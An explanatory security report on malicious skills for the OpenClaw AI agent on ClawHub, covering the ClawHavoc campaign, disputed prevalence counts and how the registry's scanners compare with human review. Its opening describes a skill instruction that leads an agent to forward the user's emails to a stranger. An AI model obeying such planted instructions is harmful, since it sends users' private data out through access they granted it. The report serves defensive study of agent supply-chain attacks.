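A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md. A skill for tracking parcels, for example, might tell the agent to look for shipping emails, enter each tracking number on the courier's website and report the delivery date. The agent reads the file when a request calls for it and follows the steps, using whatever access it already has. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that 44.1% of the ClawHub skills they collected also contained at least one script.

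Suppose the parcel skill's author adds a line telling the agent to copy the emails to another address. The folder still contains no harmful program, but an agent that obeys will send the user's mail to a stranger. The agent already has permission to use the mail account, which ordinary malware would first have to break into.

A skill's instructions can also mislead the user. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal examined a skill that supposedly provided financial data (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). No antivirus program flagged it, because the folder held almost no code and the harm came from a separate program that users had to download during setup.

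At first, publishers needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to put a skill on ClawHub, according to the security company Snyk (2026). Nobody reviewed skills before they went public, and publishers did not have to sign them digitally to prove who had made them.

### The campaign of January and February 2026

The attacks began within days of OpenClaw becoming popular. The earliest malicious skill in the research group OpenSourceMalware's timeline dates from 27 January. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported a total of 14 malicious skills for January. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February.

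The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Most were disguised as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube, with instructions to install another program first. That program could steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

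A few accounts published most of the malicious skills. VirusTotal traced 314 to a single user. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, 677 of them from one, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Some malicious skills had thousands of downloads, but there is no reliable count of victims. Snyk cautioned that not every malicious skill leads to a successful attack.

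ClawHub eventually removed the skills used in these early campaigns or marked them as malicious, according to Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks. Snyk found eight malicious skills still available when it published its study on 5 February.

Steinberger also added a way for users to report skills, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation says the registry automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. At least four people therefore have to notice a problem, perhaps after installing the skill, before the registry automatically hides it. Four people acting together could also hide an honest competitor's skill until a moderator restored it.

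ClawHub's more ambitious response was to start scanning every skill with VirusTotal in February, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported. ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each new skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has not analysed the skill before, ClawHub uploads the whole folder, and a language model reads the instructions and any scripts to work out what they would do. ClawHub automatically approves a skill that the model classifies as benign, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It repeats the scans daily.

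OpenClaw called its checks on add-ons "not a silver bullet" and warned that harmful instructions in plain language might not match any known threat. Fingerprint searches for abuse images in LAION's data could likewise miss images that had not already been identified.

### Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of the share of skills that are bad range from less than 1% to almost half. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found far fewer malicious skills than Koi did in a sample of similar size. ClawHub's own figures vary just as widely, depending on whether they include suspicious skills.

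| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 (about 8%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 OpenClaw skills | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Malicious, confirmed by people | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk, same sample | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
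| Snyk, same sample | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Study cited by Holzbauer and colleagues | 31,132 on two other registries | Any vulnerability | 26.1% |
| OpenClaw, June | 67,453 on ClawHub | Judged malicious | 206 (0.3%) |
| OpenClaw, same sample | 67,453 | Judged suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) |

Koi's 12% figure mostly reflects one campaign, ClawHavoc, near its peak. The attackers published many near-identical skills under slightly different names, and Koi counted each copy separately. Outside the 335 ClawHavoc skills, six of the other 2,522 were malicious, or about 0.2%.

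The campaign may also explain most of the difference between Koi's count and the 49 in *ClawdPwned*, which covered 301 fewer skills and found 292 fewer malicious ones. *ClawdPwned* may have collected its sample before the largest batch of uploads, or after ClawHub had removed it. This is an inference, because the abstract does not date the sample. The two teams may also have judged borderline skills differently. The abstract's percentages for types of attack, such as 92.4% for disclosing sensitive information, do not match any whole number out of 49, so they probably describe a larger group.

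The claim that about a quarter of skills are vulnerable is compatible with either count, because it is based on skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, not ClawHub, and includes careless work. A skill with a password written into its text is vulnerable even if its author meant no harm. In Snyk's sample, 1.9% of skills were malicious and 36.8% had security flaws, but Snyk's headline wrongly describes all 1,467 flawed skills as "malicious payloads".

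Scanners may also raise many false alarms. As of March, ClawHub's scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. They took 2,887 flagged cases from the registries they studied and compared each skill with the GitHub project it belonged to. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that context can explain many alarming features, but a skill can fit its project and still be harmful. The comparison is also less informative about ClawHub, which hosts skills itself instead of linking to GitHub projects.

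The count of 206 malicious skills in OpenClaw's June data does not measure how often attackers tried to publish, because ClawHub had already removed many earlier attempts. The count also depends on how ClawHub's own system classified skills, and nobody had independently tested that system's accuracy.

### Twice as many skills in three months

In the largest independent study of the registry, Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, a rise of 95% in 91 days. The number of new listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May. Half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer, while the most popular tenth accounted for 47% of all downloads.

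Few users left any sign that they had examined what they installed. Only 1.72% of listings had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. Users can star a skill without reading it, and some who read one will have left no feedback. Almost every listing named its owner, so users could usually see who had published a skill, but they had little way to tell whether anyone had checked it.

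Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of 12 kinds of privileged access, such as running commands or using passwords. They found at least one in 85.06% of the skills and four or more in about a quarter. Signs of running commands and of using a network each appeared in more than half, but signs of destructive actions in only 1.6%.

These figures show what the text mentions, not what an agent does when it follows the instructions. A web address alone could count as a sign of network access. Most skills need some access, which is unsurprising because a skill with none would rarely be useful. It is more worrying that 42,160 readable skills had signs of privileged access but no stars or comments. Skills without feedback did not have more of these signs on average than skills with comments, so users were not neglecting the most privileged skills in particular.

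Simple statistics could not replace reading the skills. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of scripts, predicted which skills would still be listed about three weeks later. None did so consistently. A listed skill is not necessarily safe, but the result is a reason not to base a permanent trust score on popularity.

Outsiders also lost some of the evidence they needed to check the registry. During the study, the public archive of skill files became inaccessible, and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments. In June, however, OpenClaw published the scan results for 67,453 skills, which allowed others to study its scanners.

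### How the scanners compared with human judgement

ClawHub had three scanners when Xiong and Zhang collected their data. One used a language model, one used static analysis, which searches a skill for known dangerous patterns without running it, and the third was VirusTotal. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills, but they disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. Of the 61,990, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 446 by all three.

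*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) found similarly little agreement among a set of scanners that included SkillSpector, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. OpenClaw said this was because each scanner looks for a different kind of risk. That is plausible, but scanners that make unrelated mistakes would also disagree.

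Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' results with human judgement to find out how often the scanners were right. They could use only skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy from March, which left a pool of 276. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154. They drew 180 cases from the pool, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, deliberately including rare combinations of scanner results.

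Two people with seven and five years' experience judged each of the 180 cases separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved human review. Any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money was enough, which is a much lower bar than malice. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the cases so that the results represented all 276 skills.

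The language-model scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that deserved review (its sensitivity), compared with 25.11% for VirusTotal and 21.67% for static analysis. The table applies these rates to 100 skills that deserve review. For every 100 such skills, the pool contains about 158 others, and flagging one of those is a false alarm.

| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61 | 39 | 30 |
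| VirusTotal | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| Static analysis | 22 | 78 | 7 |
| Any of the three | 65 | 35 | 49 |

The false-alarm figures and the last row follow from the study's other rates. Together, the three scanners find only about four more skills than the language model does alone, and they add about 19 false alarms. If the scanners had complemented one another well, the combined figure should have been much higher. But the estimates are imprecise, and the language model's true figure for this pool could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 70.

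The test is also somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, which specialises in malware and doesn't cover every concern a careful reviewer might raise. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious in June, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, according to Koc. But ClawHub's system receives the scanners' results before it reaches a verdict, so it may simply have followed VirusTotal. The figures also leave out any malware that all of them missed.

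None of these rates can be applied to the whole registry. The 276 skills were less than half of 1% of those with results from all three scanners, and the matching requirement favoured older skills that had not changed since March. Nobody knows whether newer or frequently updated skills have the same problems or are equally easy to scan. About 39% of the pool deserved review, but multiplying that share by 65,175, which gives more than 25,000 skills, would not be a reliable estimate.

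Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub despite the scanning. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned their publishers' accounts. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn reports that another registry, skills.sh, also still listed a malicious skill, which had passed three scans.

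ClawHub has since changed its checks. By June it was scanning skills before publication and giving each one a Skill Card, a summary of what it does and where it came from. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now says the public audit consists of ClawHub's own risk analysis, SkillSpector and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. It does not list VirusTotal, and it warns that a "Pass" is no guarantee. The new combination may work better, but Xiong and Zhang's results cannot show whether it does.

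### What better vetting would cost

Human review has the best evidence behind it. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found concerns in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, after weighting. But human review is also the most labor-intensive remedy. At ten minutes per skill, one person would need nearly five years of full-time work to read every skill that shows a sign of privileged access. Updates would also need review. OpenClaw says it scans thousands of published versions a day, and reading even 2,000 a day at the same pace would take about 42 people. Koi concluded that manual review cannot keep up once a registry has more than 2,000 skills.

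One person could read the most-downloaded tenth of the June listings once in about seven months, covering almost half of all downloads. But this would miss new malicious skills, which can harm people before they become popular. Xiong and Zhang suggest ordering a review queue by signs of privileged access, once someone has checked how reliable those signs are. Reviewers could start with new skills that show several of these signs.

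Checking publishers would take much less work than checking skills, because a few accounts were behind most of the first campaign. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would probably have slowed the campaign considerably, with little effect on most honest authors. ClawHub now checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn and then ban them, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Anyone can still upload a skill from a GitHub account that is, in OpenClaw's words, "old enough to pass the upload gate".

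An official-looking name is not enough reason to trust an add-on. In June the company Manifold Security found 23 add-ons by outsiders whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", according to *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-generated brief from DoNews. There was no evidence that they contained malicious code, but ClawHub removed them and tightened its naming rules. Verifying who owns a name would make impersonation harder, but a verified author can still write a skill carelessly or lose control of an account. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub projects that an outsider could have taken over, affecting 121 skills on other registries.

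Restricting what a skill may do could limit the damage when scanners and reviewers miss something. *ClawdPwned* proposes that each skill declare the permissions it needs, receive only the passwords relevant to its task and ask before taking certain actions. A weather skill would then have no access to email. This would require technical work on OpenClaw and patience from users, who had already complained about tighter limits on its workspace, according to GitHub. Frequent approval requests also tend to become a formality, as Auto-GPT's option to approve several commands at once showed.

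The principle is sound, but the audit's abstract reports no test of these measures on OpenClaw. The measures would also have done little where users installed the first campaign's malicious program themselves, because limits on the agent do not restrict its owner. Publishers also rarely declare permissions. Of the 153,986 signs of privileged access that Xiong and Zhang found, only 450 came from a skill's formal declarations. ClawHub would first have to persuade or require publishers to state what their skills need.
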